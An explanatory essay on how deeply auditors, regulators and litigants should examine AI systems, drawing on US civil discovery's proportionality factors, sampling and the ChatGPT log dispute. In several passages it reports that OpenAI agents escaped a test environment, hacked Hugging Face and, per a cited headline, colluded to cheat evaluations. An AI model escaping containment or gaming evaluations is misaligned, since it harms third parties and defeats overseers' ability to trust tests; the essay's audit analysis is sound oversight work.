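# How deeply to examine an AI system: proportionate scrutiny when stakes are high and the developer holds the information

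## Why the depth of an examination has to be chosen

An examination of an AI system is any audit, evaluation, inspection or investigation of the system or the company behind it. The examiner may be a regulator, an independent auditor, a court-appointed expert or a party to a lawsuit. The depth of an examination is how much the examiner gets to see. It ranges from a summary the company wrote for the public to the model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs), the training records and the staff who trained the model. Nobody has time to look at everything, so someone has to decide how deep to go.

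A small vendor might sell software that sorts CVs for employers. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) reports an audit of one such tool, already deployed. The auditors used 300 invented CVs, one real job advert and no data about actual applicants, so the audit put no applicant's privacy at risk. They swapped names on the CVs to test how sensitive the tool was to names. According to the paper, the worst failure is a poor reading order rather than a rejection, because the tool only suggests the order in which a recruiter should read the CVs, and the recruiter reads them all. That is perhaps a little generous, since a tired recruiter may give the last CV less attention than the first.

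Failures of a leading laboratory's newest model, by contrast, can reach people who never chose to use it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which two people from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days working on OpenAI's premises. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that was not already public. The investigators state that OpenAI made no redactions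 that mattered to their conclusions, other than those they note. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts in future investigations to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

How deeply to examine an AI system depends on the question being asked as well as the size of the system. A job applicant who suspects that a small CV-screening tool marked her down for her age needs the records of her own case, not just a summary. A business that wants to know whether a laboratory's large model writes decent French can find out by using it.

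### Who examines, and what they examine

A developer builds an AI system and a deployer puts it to use, though one company often does both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts companies as developers of the most capable AI if they train models from scratch or significantly extend what an existing model can do. The examiner may be a regulator, who enforces public rules; an auditor, who checks claims, systems and practices against a stated standard; or a litigant, who wants evidence for a claim or a defence.

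Hiring software has attracted all of these examiners, and they have looked for different things:

- **A regulator.** The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024, with the companies' consent. The National Law Review counts 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, and mentions missing accuracy tests and needless collection of personal data among the weaknesses. The companies accepted every recommendation at least in part, according to ICO (2024).
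- **An auditor.** New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers that use automated hiring tools commission an independent bias audit each year. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind what AI agents claim, notes that the city's rule defines this audit as a comparison of selection rates across protected groups. An auditor can do that with outcome data alone.
- **A litigant.** In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let applicants pursue the software vendor itself, as an "agent" of the employers that used its product, and conditionally certified a nationwide age-discrimination action. Plaintiffs in such a case may want the reasoning behind individual scores, which is far more than a table of selection rates.

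An examiner also has to be clear about whether the target is a model or a product. The model is the trained component, and the product, which engineers often call the system, is the model plus everything around it, including standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, databases the model can search, and tools it can use. Findings about one do not always hold for the other. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help cause harm inside software that chains many steps together, while a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

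For the CV tool, the distinction determines who can answer a request. Résumé screening software combines separate components for reading and matching documents, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) traces how bias spreads through such dependencies. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) hypothesizes that many smaller companies and government agencies use general language models for hiring with little or no modification. If that hypothesis is right, a small vendor has no training records to hand over, and the examiner must request them from the laboratory that made the model or proceed without them.

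### What an examiner can ask for

Brundage and colleagues list nearly forty kinds of material, from published research to casual conversations with employees. Most requests draw on the following.

| Material | What it can show | What it costs or exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the developer claims | Next to nothing |
| Test results | How the system performed, and whether the tests were sound | Test questions that lose their value once known; in biology, sometimes hazardous content |
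| Usage logs | What the system did for real users | Users' private data; a great deal to search |
| Training records | Which data and methods shaped the model | Trade secrets; personal data in the training material |
| Source code | How the model, filters and tools fit together | Trade secrets; routes of attack |
| Weights | The model's inner workings, and its behaviour without safeguards | Theft of the model itself |
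| Internal messages | What staff knew, and when | Security weaknesses; embarrassment; time for legal review |
| Interviews | Whether staff follow the written procedures | Working hours of the people who run the system |

This order is rough, because a single interview takes less work than a search of a year's logs and may reveal something more damaging. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, instead sort the material by security risk and ask what an auditor loses without each kind. Organisation charts and policies carry little risk, but they show only what a company intends. Written procedures show whether the design is adequate, but they carry moderate risk because an adversary who knows how a safeguard works can plan around it. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive still, and without them an auditor cannot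 tell whether staff follow the design. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found a systematic failure to follow documented procedures. Technical material such as weights and detailed logs carries the highest risk, and an auditor who lacks it can say little about the model directly.

A shallower request can be enough. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether bad actors could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous purposes. The reviewers worked from documents about the method, without access to the weights, and ran no tests of their own. They still produced recommendations, though their assurance covered only the method.

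Deeper examinations cost more because the material takes longer to read, needs rarer expertise and requires tighter security. Brundage and colleagues estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty". An audit that lasts a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on an API, the interface through which outside software queries a model, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit of several months with a partial view of the internals might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access might cost several million dollars a year. These estimates may omit some costs. The three Hugging Face investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in API credits that the company supplied, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

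Even ordinary API access can expose a model. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used it to work out a model's hidden characteristics, extract its training data and train imitations of it. Stolen weights are worse, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### Asking for what one has not seen

Information asymmetry means that one side holds most of the relevant information and the other can get it only by asking. In an examination, the developer knows what its files contain, or can find out. The examiner has to say what information it wants and why it needs it before seeing any of it.

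This puts the examiner at a disadvantage. A vague request invites the objection that it is a fishing expedition, while the answer to a precise one may leave out a related document that the request didn't cover. The examiner will also not think to ask about some things, because a large developer keeps internal research models, partner previews and customised versions that outsiders may never have heard of. And when the developer objects that a search would take months, the examiner has little way to check. At least one US court has responded to this last problem. *The Proportionality Principle*, a law-journal article, reports that the court in *Doe v. Trustees of Boston College* wanted a "stronger showing of burden and expense" from the party with superior access before excusing it from producing material.

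But a developer can hold information without knowing it. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers in charge, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If a regulator had asked for a list of serious incidents during that week, an honest reply would have omitted the most serious one. An examiner with access to the raw logs could have found it. So deeper access can matter even when nobody suspects the developer of hiding anything.

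The developer doesn't see everything either. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. For example, an employer that uses a CV tool knows which candidates it hired, but the vendor may not.

In practice, the imbalance affects who examines the system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI built into larger systems, found that only a quarter discussed explicit involvement by the vendor. Nearly three quarters were internal audits, and the review suggests that developers and managers may have had a prominent role because they already had access. A legal right to information helps less when enforcement is weak, as the review notes of Europe's data protection law.

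### Too shallow and too deep

An examination that is too shallow misses faults and gives false confidence to everyone who relies on it. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, and simulated a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different input. They then trained a detector to catch the swaps. When the detector had access only to the yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and neither more queries nor a larger detector helped. It did better once it had access to the inside of the classifier. These are toy models and the exact scores matter little, but the experiment shows that some questions can't be settled by collecting more shallow evidence.

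An audit can create false confidence even when nobody is dishonest. Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A laboratory's public product may be well controlled while an internal tool with broader permissions is not. Or the company may enable a new tool or loosen a filter after the auditor has left. The finding remains true of the version tested, but customers will assume it applies to what they are using.

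Examining a system too deeply wastes money, exposes secrets and private data, and ties up people who are in short supply. Another experiment by Goyal and colleagues is directly relevant to the CV tool. It tested ways to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, which is close to what a New York bias audit measures. With a reasonably large estimating program, extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be estimated from outputs alone. An auditor measuring it would do better to send more test CVs than to demand the vendor's weights, which would create a security risk for very little benefit.

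People are the harder constraint. Many experts on the most capable AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. The developer's staff are scarce too, and Gomez and colleagues warn that each extra round of interviews, document requests and follow-up draws people away from safety and engineering work. Lawyers face a similar problem. *Proportionality and Beyond* quotes a court in *Bagley v. Yale University* that mockingly listed the ingredients of a dispute over electronic records: a large institution, the files of as many people as come to mind, a full page of search terms, and ill will.

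An examination that goes too deep is easier to notice than one that is too shallow. The excess shows up in an invoice, a complaint or a leak, but a missed fault may stay hidden until it hurts someone, and a clean report gives nobody a reason to look again. Examiners can also make both errors in one examination, for instance by demanding model weights they don't need and never interviewing the engineer who switched off a safeguard.

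### Why civil discovery is a useful comparison

US civil courts have long faced this choice in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant information. Discovery resembles an AI examination in that the party requesting documents has not seen them, the party holding them would rather not produce them, and the judge who must settle the dispute usually knows less than either.

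Since December 2015, Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has allowed a party to obtain information only if it is both relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, as the official committee note in EDRM's *Rule 26* explains. Proportionality means that the depth and cost of a demand fit what is at stake and what the demand is likely to reveal. The rule lists six factors for judging this, including the parties' relative access to information. The rule-makers received more than 2,000 comments on the draft, and Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015) records concern that several of the factors were ambiguous. The guidelines were meant to turn the factors into working practice.

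AI auditing has nothing as developed, and it also lacks the written complaint that sets out the dispute in every lawsuit. A judge can check whether the documents requested would help to prove or disprove anything in the complaint. An auditor looking for unknown dangers in a new model has to decide what is relevant before deciding how much of it to ask for.

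## The six factors that size discovery in US civil cases

Rule 26(b)(1), the part of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that sets the scope of discovery, requires a request to be both relevant and proportional. A request that fails either test is out of bounds, and passing both does not open up privileged material, such as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer. The court and the parties judge proportionality by considering six factors:

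- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount in controversy, meaning the money the parties stand to gain or lose
- relative access to information, meaning how much of the relevant material each side can already reach
- the resources each side has
- the importance of the discovery, meaning how much it would help to settle the issues
- whether the burden or cost of responding would be greater than the likely benefit

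*Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* contains the full wording and the committee note, which explains what the drafters meant.

A discovery request can be relevant but disproportionate. Suppose a rejected applicant sues the vendor of a CV-screening tool for age discrimination, and the vendor admits that the tool reads graduation dates. Engineers' emails about this would be relevant, but searching for them just to prove the admitted fact would be wasted effort. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies calls discovery into undisputed facts "often inherently disproportionate" because it yields no benefit.

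### How the factors came into the rule

US judges have had an explicit duty to cut back excessive discovery since 1983. That year's amendment required them to limit discovery that was unduly burdensome or expensive, given the needs of the case, the money at stake, the parties' resources and the importance of the issues. Lawyers also had to sign each request, response and objection to certify that it met a similar standard. The drafters observed that judges had been reluctant to limit discovery.

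A 1993 amendment added two more factors, the importance of the discovery and its burden weighed against its benefit. It also put the factors in a separate paragraph, where they could look like exceptions to the scope of discovery rather than part of its definition. The committee later suggested that this may have accidentally weakened the rule. In 2000, because it had so often heard that courts were not using the limits, the committee added a cross-reference to them, which it described as "otherwise redundant". Grimm, a federal judge, says that for more than thirty years the rule-makers kept amending the rules to make judges control discovery, while lawyers and their clients complained that judges had not done so.

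In *The Nuts and Bolts of the 2015 Discovery Amendments*, published in Judicature, Judge Campbell, who chaired the committee, traces the 2015 change to a 2010 conference at Duke University. The committee moved the factors back into the definition of scope, so a party may no longer request disproportionate discovery. It also listed the importance of the issues before the amount of money at stake. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies says the new order was meant to defeat any argument that money mattered most because it was listed first.

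Relative access to information was the only new factor, although the committee thought the older wording already implied it. When one party, often an individual plaintiff, has much less information than the other, the committee wrote in its note that the burden of responding often falls more heavily on the party with more information, "and properly so". A company therefore cannot resist a request merely because it will hand over far more information than it receives.

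Either side can abuse the imbalance in information. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies points out that a party with few documents can make unreasonable demands with little risk of facing similar ones, while a party with many can stall or answer too narrowly.

### What each factor measures

None of the six factors has a preset weight, and a factor's weight can change as a case develops. Important issues can outweigh a small sum of money. The committee's examples were employment practices and free speech, whose importance may go far beyond the amount in dispute. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, cites *Jenkins v. United Gas Corp.*, a 1968 employment case, in its *Commentary on Proportionality in Electronic Discovery* (2017). The appeals court acknowledged that the employee's claim for past wages might be tiny, but held that it was enough to launch a full inquiry into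 whether the employer had an unlawful motive. The same reasoning would help a job applicant who lost little money if the software that ranked her CV also ranks thousands of other people.

But an important issue does not justify every request. In a 2014 case against the University of Nebraska at Kearney, the court refused the US government's request because it was too broad and would have intruded on students' privacy.

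The amount in controversy is usually what the plaintiff claims, or could claim in good faith. It includes the monetary value of a court order to do something or stop doing it. The estimate can change as the parties learn more.

Resources include people and technology as well as money. A rich party does not have to produce everything it can afford to, and a poor party cannot refuse a request just because it would be difficult to meet. Courts also consider the other demands on the people involved. The Sedona Conference cites *Hunter v. Ohio Indemnity Co.*, in which the court would not let a party question someone who knew little about the case and was caring for a spouse with a life-threatening illness. A safety engineer at an AI company has less reason to be excused, but an examiner should still ask what work would stop during a week of interviews.

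The importance of the discovery depends on how central an issue is to the case and how much the material would help resolve it. A document that would settle a side issue may be worth less than one that partly clarifies the main issue. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies states that no fixed ratio of burden to benefit separates a proportionate request from a disproportionate one.

An AI examiner can turn the factors into questions:

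| Factor | Question for an AI examiner |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | If the system fails, could it harm people's health, rights or safety, including people who never chose to use it? |
| Amount in controversy | What would a wrong conclusion cost in money, and who would pay? |
| Relative access to information | Can the examiner learn this from public documents or by testing the product, or does only the developer have it? |
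| Resources | What staff, computing power and secure facilities does each side have, and what other work would the examination interrupt? |
| Importance of the discovery | Which conclusion might change once the examiner has seen this material? |
| Burden against benefit | What would the request cost in work, security and privacy, and would a cheaper source answer the same question? |

The amount in controversy is the hardest factor to apply to AI audits. It depends on the value a plaintiff normally has to put on a claim, and an auditor looking for unknown dangers in a new model has no such claim. The harm a wrong conclusion would cause is a workable substitute, but for a new model any estimate of that harm may be little better than a guess.

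For the applicant with the age complaint, the issue is important, though the amount of money at stake is probably small. Only the vendor has her score and the data behind it, and those records bear directly on her complaint. Retrieving one person's file should be cheap even for a small firm. Together, these factors support a request for her records and the settings that applied to her application, but not for the model weights. Disclosing the weights would expose the vendor to theft, and she might learn nothing from them about her own case that she couldn't learn from the records.

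### From request to order

A party normally has 30 days to answer a request for documents in writing. The requesting party can deliver the request before the first planning conference so that both sides can discuss it there. In that case, the 30 days start at the conference.

For each item, the responding party must either agree to produce the material or object with specific reasons. If it objects to only part of a request, it must produce the rest. Since 2015 it must also state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. Companies used to list several objections, hand over some documents and leave the other side unsure whether anything was missing.

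The lawyers then try to settle their differences. A judge may require them to request a conference with the court before filing a motion, and the Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies suggests that the judge ask for a short letter, often no more than two pages, that describes the dispute without arguing it. If the conference fails, the requesting party can file a motion to compel production, and the judge orders all, part or none of it. The responding party can also act first by asking for a protective order, which can restrict disclosure or allocate its cost. The responding party ordinarily pays for its own response, though a judge can shift some of the cost for good cause.

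Under the committee note, each party should explain what it is likely to know best. A party that claims undue burden ordinarily has "far better information — perhaps the only information" about that burden, so it should supply the details. A party that claims the material is important should explain how it bears on the issues as that party understands them. The judge considers both explanations along with the other factors.

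To show burden adequately, a party needs to give numbers. The law firm Finnegan quotes a court that wanted to know how long compliance would take, how many sources the party would have to contact and how many documents might be responsive. In *Finisar v. Nistica*, which The Sedona Conference cites, the court expected a party complaining of too many search results to have run the search, counted the results and found examples of irrelevant ones.

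Courts reject boilerplate objections, such as "unduly burdensome and disproportionate", because the judge has nothing to weigh. In *Ashmore v. Allied Energy*, the company provided no invoice, cost estimate or information about its finances, and the court held that it could not show an undue burden. By contrast, the employer in *Duhigg v. Goodwill Industries* estimated that producing emails containing the plaintiff's name would cost at least $45,825, and the court refused to order their production.

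Even a real burden may not excuse a party from producing information. Klonoff (2018), in *Application of the New "Proportionality" Discovery Rule in Class Actions*, describes *Meredith v. United Collection Bureau*, a suit over automated calls to wrong numbers. The company objected that extracting the call data would require writing new software, which would take many days. The court accepted that there was some burden but ordered production because the likely benefit was greater. A developer that has to write a script to pull its model's safety-test records could expect a similar ruling if the records matter enough.

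A party can also create its own burden. In *Guardiola v. Renown Health*, the court rejected a claim that old emails were too costly to retrieve, because the company had chosen to keep them on disaster-recovery tapes. According to The Sedona Conference, courts should give less weight to costs that result from a party's storage policy, unless the policy serves a reasonable business purpose. The same rule would be useful in AI examinations, because without it a developer that keeps poor training records could cite their disorder as a reason not to search them.

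An auditor working by agreement has no judge to rule on how these factors apply. The contract has to name someone to decide, or the developer will be able to block a request by objecting to it.

### Sampling and phasing

A judge who doesn't know what a large store of records contains can order a search of a sample first. In *McPeek v. Ashcroft* (2001), the court hesitated to make the US Justice Department restore its backup tapes, so it ordered a test search of part of the data to find out whether a fuller restoration would be worthwhile. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), the court used a small sample of backup tapes to help decide who should pay for restoring the others. Sampling later came up in disputes over OpenAI's chat logs.

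Parties can sample documents to estimate how much relevant material exists and what it would cost to review. Sampling can also help settle disputes over search terms. In a price-fixing case about lithium-ion batteries, the court ordered random sampling of the documents returned by the disputed search terms and required the responding party to disclose every document in the sample that was not privileged. The requesting party could then judge for itself whether the terms were too broad.

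Random samples are much worse at finding rare events. If an examiner draws 1,000 logs at random from a million and finds nothing relevant, the 95 per cent upper limit is still about 0.3 per cent, or roughly 3,000 relevant logs. That may be good enough for estimating how often a CV tool misreads a degree, but an examiner looking for the one time an AI agent broke out of its test environment needs a targeted search or an alert from the monitoring system.

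Phasing means starting with the most useful and accessible material and using it to decide what to request next. Klonoff gives the example of *Miner v. Government Payment Service* (2017), in which the plaintiff sued over card fees on bail payments in one Illinois county but wanted documents about the whole state. The court ordered the company to produce its contracts with every county in Illinois, denied the rest of the statewide request, and let the plaintiff's lawyers make further requests after reading the contracts. An AI examiner could similarly ask for a list of model versions and the products that use them before deciding which versions to test.

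Requesters fear that phased discovery will end after the first phase, while responders fear that a second phase will follow regardless of what the first finds. To address the requesters' concern, the Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies says that a second-phase request needs no stronger justification than a first-phase request. It also advises judges to consider setting an interim deadline, and to decide in advance whether a witness may have to testify twice.

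Lawyers don't seem to start with the most important information very often. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Survey of Counsel Concerning 2015 Discovery Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2019) asked how often parties first request the information most likely to resolve the central issues and leave broader requests until later. About 17 per cent of respondents answered "always" or "usually", and 37 per cent answered "seldom" or "never". Most of the others reported no change.

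Phasing also depends on the material for later phases still existing. The Sedona Conference warns that a mistake about what to preserve can destroy evidence permanently, while a mistake about what to produce can usually be corrected. An examiner can therefore reasonably ask a developer to keep far more than the examiner asks to see, although storing users' conversations for a long time reduces their privacy.

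### Having to ask before seeing

The main criticism of proportionality is that it rewards a party for knowing what it will find. Katz (2017) argues that the 2015 rule requires a requester to have some notion of what it is looking for before finding it. On this view, discovery narrows the issues when it should help develop them, and worsens the information asymmetry. Pettit-Toledo's *The Politics of Proportionality in State Civil Rulemaking* summarises the objections of other critics, who also argue that the amendments sharply limit parties' ability to develop claims through discovery.

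Judges have recognised this problem for years. In *Peskoff v. Faber* (2007), which concerned a forensic search of computer files, the court remarked that it could assess the importance of the results only after the search. An AI examiner who asks to read a developer's internal messages has the same difficulty, because nobody outside the developer knows what is in them.

The committee anticipated this objection and accepted in its note that a requester may know little about the burden of responding, and that parties may begin discovery without fully appreciating the factors. The requester does not have to address every factor. It only needs to explain why the material is important to the issues as it understands them. It may also use discovery to find out what records exist and where they are, because a good request may require detailed knowledge of the other side's information systems. This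 is probably the most useful part of the reply for an AI examiner, since a request for an inventory of logs, test results and model versions takes little effort and makes the next request more precise.

Later rulings mostly support the committee. In *Carr v. State Farm*, one of the first decisions under the new rule, the court held that the allocation of burdens had "not fundamentally changed", according to Wiggin and Dana's *Cases Applying the Amended Federal Rules*. Klonoff found the same in class actions, where courts still required the objecting party to show why a request was disproportionate.

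Many plaintiffs' lawyers, however, report that courts make the requesting party show proportionality first, which the committee had not intended. In the Bolch Judicial Institute's survey, 53 per cent of lawyers who usually represent plaintiffs said this happened "always" or "usually", compared with 21 per cent of those who usually represent defendants. Published opinions may understate how often it happens, because a judge can demand an explanation in a telephone conference that leaves no written ruling. Or plaintiffs' lawyers may notice the demand more because they are the ones who have to meet it.

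The guidance has also become a little more demanding of requesters. The 2015 Duke guidelines advised a requester facing an objection to be prepared to explain why it wanted the information and why it expected to find it. The third edition, published as Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments Concerning Proportionality*, still rejects any requirement to show proportionality in advance, but when a dispute arises, it makes the requester responsible for explaining how the expected information would help resolve a disputed point in a claim or defence. A plaintiff with a complaint on file can do that, but an AI auditor without one would first have to write down the questions the audit should answer.

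### Whether the 2015 change altered outcomes

Chief Justice John Roberts called the 2015 amendments a "big deal". Lawyers on both sides expected them to help defendants, but the evidence since then is mixed.

*Mountain or Molehill?* (Baicker-McKee, 2017) examined early decisions and found a "staggering change" in how often parties and courts used proportionality to narrow or eliminate discovery. Baicker-McKee cautioned that he could not tell from the data whether the change would last. Klonoff read about 135 published class-action rulings from December 2015 to April 2018 and concluded that almost all of them would have come out the same way under the old rule. Courts still cited older cases and examined each request in detail. In about 15 per cent of the cases, the defendant wanted more discovery from the plaintiff.

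These findings are compatible. Judges may now use the word "proportionality" for limits they would once have imposed as protection against undue burden. Klonoff's conclusion also rests on his judgement of how each case would have gone before 2015, and he sat on the committee that wrote the amendments. He acknowledges that published rulings do not show lawsuits plaintiffs never filed, requests they trimmed in advance or compromises they made in private. Some judges may also have relied on older cases because they missed the change. In *Judicial Mistakes in Discovery*, Zambrano (2018) uses the amendment to study whether errors in lawyers' briefs lead judges to apply superseded law.

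Lawyers' accounts of the factors depend heavily on whom they represent. The Bolch Judicial Institute surveyed lawyers through their organisations and received 503 responses, which were not a random sample. About 53 per cent said that lawyers or the court always or usually discussed the factors when making or answering initial requests. Roughly half had seen no effect on cost, while 27 per cent reported savings and 21 per cent increases. Fifty-four per cent of the plaintiffs' lawyers called the factors' effect unfair or very unfair, compared with 4 per cent of the defence lawyers.

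Hollingsworth LLP, a firm that represents corporate defendants, complains instead that many courts still do not analyse the six factors thoroughly, a decade after the amendment. It advises defendants to address each factor and bring hard evidence of cost. An AI examiner could similarly record an answer to each question before sending a request, so that a developer or a later reviewer can see which answer they disagree with.

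## How courts sized discovery from OpenAI and Anthropic

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of Times articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers and book authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling all the cases together. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which under US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent. The publishers wanted to see users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations, so the court had to decide how many the publishers could see.

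### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs related to their articles. Each log records one conversation, including the user's prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search the logs because it compresses them for long-term storage, and it would have to decompress billions to find every mention of the Times. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample. OpenAI (2025) recounts the dispute in its first objection to the eventual order.

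On 20 May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion chat logs, and in June OpenAI offered up to 20 million. In July the publishers asked the court to order 120 million. They eventually accepted 20 million, and in August they sent OpenAI a list of the logs they wanted. They said they would continue to seek a larger sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

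In October OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the logs related to the publishers' work. The publishers accused it of going back on an agreement to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI says it never agreed to that, and that the parties had not yet discussed which logs the publishers would receive. Parties negotiating a sample should agree at the start on both how many records the developer will retrieve and which of them the other side may read.

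Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported on 10 November. In December she refused to reconsider and told OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026.

### Private conversations and fair use

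OpenAI based its case on the publishers' own estimate that only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations involved their work. More than 99.99 per cent of the sample was therefore unrelated to the alleged copying. Those conversations included questions about personal finances, immigration status and relationships from users who had no part in the lawsuit and no opportunity to object.

OpenAI was already de-identifying the logs by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. In an updated objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that this would leave in medical details, trading strategies and other private matters. It added that two Times reporters had identified one of the 650,000 anonymised users whose searches AOL released in 2006. The Times had so far successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chat logs.

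As an alternative, OpenAI proposed search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in an article. Classifiers would sort the remaining logs by type of use, so nobody would have to read them. OpenAI cited *Nichols v. Noom*, in which another judge in the same district ordered the use of search terms for chats with a weight-loss coach. It also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations because the order was not limited to relevant ones.

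Wang found that logs without copied text still mattered to the fair use defence. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that fair use depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the original works. A broad range of logs could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with those works. OpenAI also wanted to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the plaintiffs' work. Data Privacy and Security Insider observes that a company's choice of defence can affect how much of its data the other side may see.

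Wang relied on three safeguards to protect users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, their de-identification, and a protective order restricting their use. Stein agreed that these were sufficient. He distinguished the wiretaps in *Rajaratnam*, which were secret and possibly illegal, from conversations that users had voluntarily submitted to OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

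The safeguards address only part of OpenAI's objection. A smaller sample exposes fewer people but does not protect those still in it, and de-identification leaves in much of what they would want to keep private. Their privacy depends almost entirely on the protective order. Stein did not have to decide whether he would have chosen the same sample himself, because he could overturn Wang's orders only if they were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law".

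### How many logs are enough

At the publishers' estimated rate, 20 million logs contain between 200 and 1,200 relevant ones. The precision of any estimate from the sample depends on that count. Across many random samples of 20 million logs, averaging 200 relevant logs each, the count would vary with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of logs in a sample and p is the share that are relevant. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count, np.

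For an average of 200 logs, the standard deviation is the square root of 200, or about 14. About 95 per cent of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, which here means 28 logs either way, or 14 per cent. For an average of 1,200, the margin is 68 logs either way, or about 6 per cent. The relative margin of error is therefore 1.96 divided by the square root of the expected count, so a sample a tenth of the size has a relative margin about 3.2 times as wide (the square root of ten).

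| Logs in the sample | Relevant logs expected | Margin of error as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20 to 120 | 44% to 18% |
| 5 million | 50 to 300 | 28% to 11% |
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | 14% to 6% |
| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | 6% to 2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | 1.7% to 0.7% |

A sample of 2 million logs that would contain 20 instances of copying on average could easily contain 11 or 29, which makes it a poor basis for a claim about how often ChatGPT copies. Going from 20 million logs to 120 million would have exposed another 100 million conversations to reduce the margin of error from 14 per cent to 6 per cent, and a fair use ruling seems unlikely to depend on that difference.

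The margins in the table hardly depend on what share of all logs the sample represents. The National Law Review gives that share as 0.5 per cent, but it must be nearer 0.1 per cent or lower if OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs.

Finding individual examples of copying was a better reason for the publishers to want more logs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and seek damages for each article. Even 1,200 relevant logs could reveal copying from only a tiny fraction of those works, so a sample large enough to estimate the rate of copying may still be far too small to identify the works copied.

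Wang's point about fair use, on the other hand, requires far fewer than 20 million logs, because a much smaller sample is enough to measure common behaviour. If 2 per cent of conversations were about the news, a random sample of 10,000 would usually give a figure between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent.

Checking OpenAI's search does require a great many logs. Suppose the search missed half of the relevant logs. At the lower estimated rate, the roughly 20 million logs that OpenAI kept back would include 100 relevant ones. The publishers would have to examine about 600,000 of the withheld logs, picked at random, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of these. At the higher rate, they would need to examine about 100,000. An order for the search results plus 600,000 rejected logs would have given the publishers a rough check on the search while exposing about 3 per cent of the sample. The check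 would have been rough because finding one missed log proves that the search was incomplete but doesn't show how many relevant logs it missed.

### The 5 million records in *Concord v. Anthropic*

In her November order, Wang faulted OpenAI for not explaining why she should not follow *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California copyright suit in which the court had required Anthropic in May 2025 to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. If relevant records were as rare in that sample as the publishers thought they were in ChatGPT's logs, the sample would contain 50 to 300 of them.

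OpenAI called *Concord* a poor precedent because Anthropic had volunteered to produce the entire sample, so the California judge never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for all of it. OpenAI added that it couldn't have made this point earlier because the publishers first raised *Concord* when both sides filed briefs at the same time.

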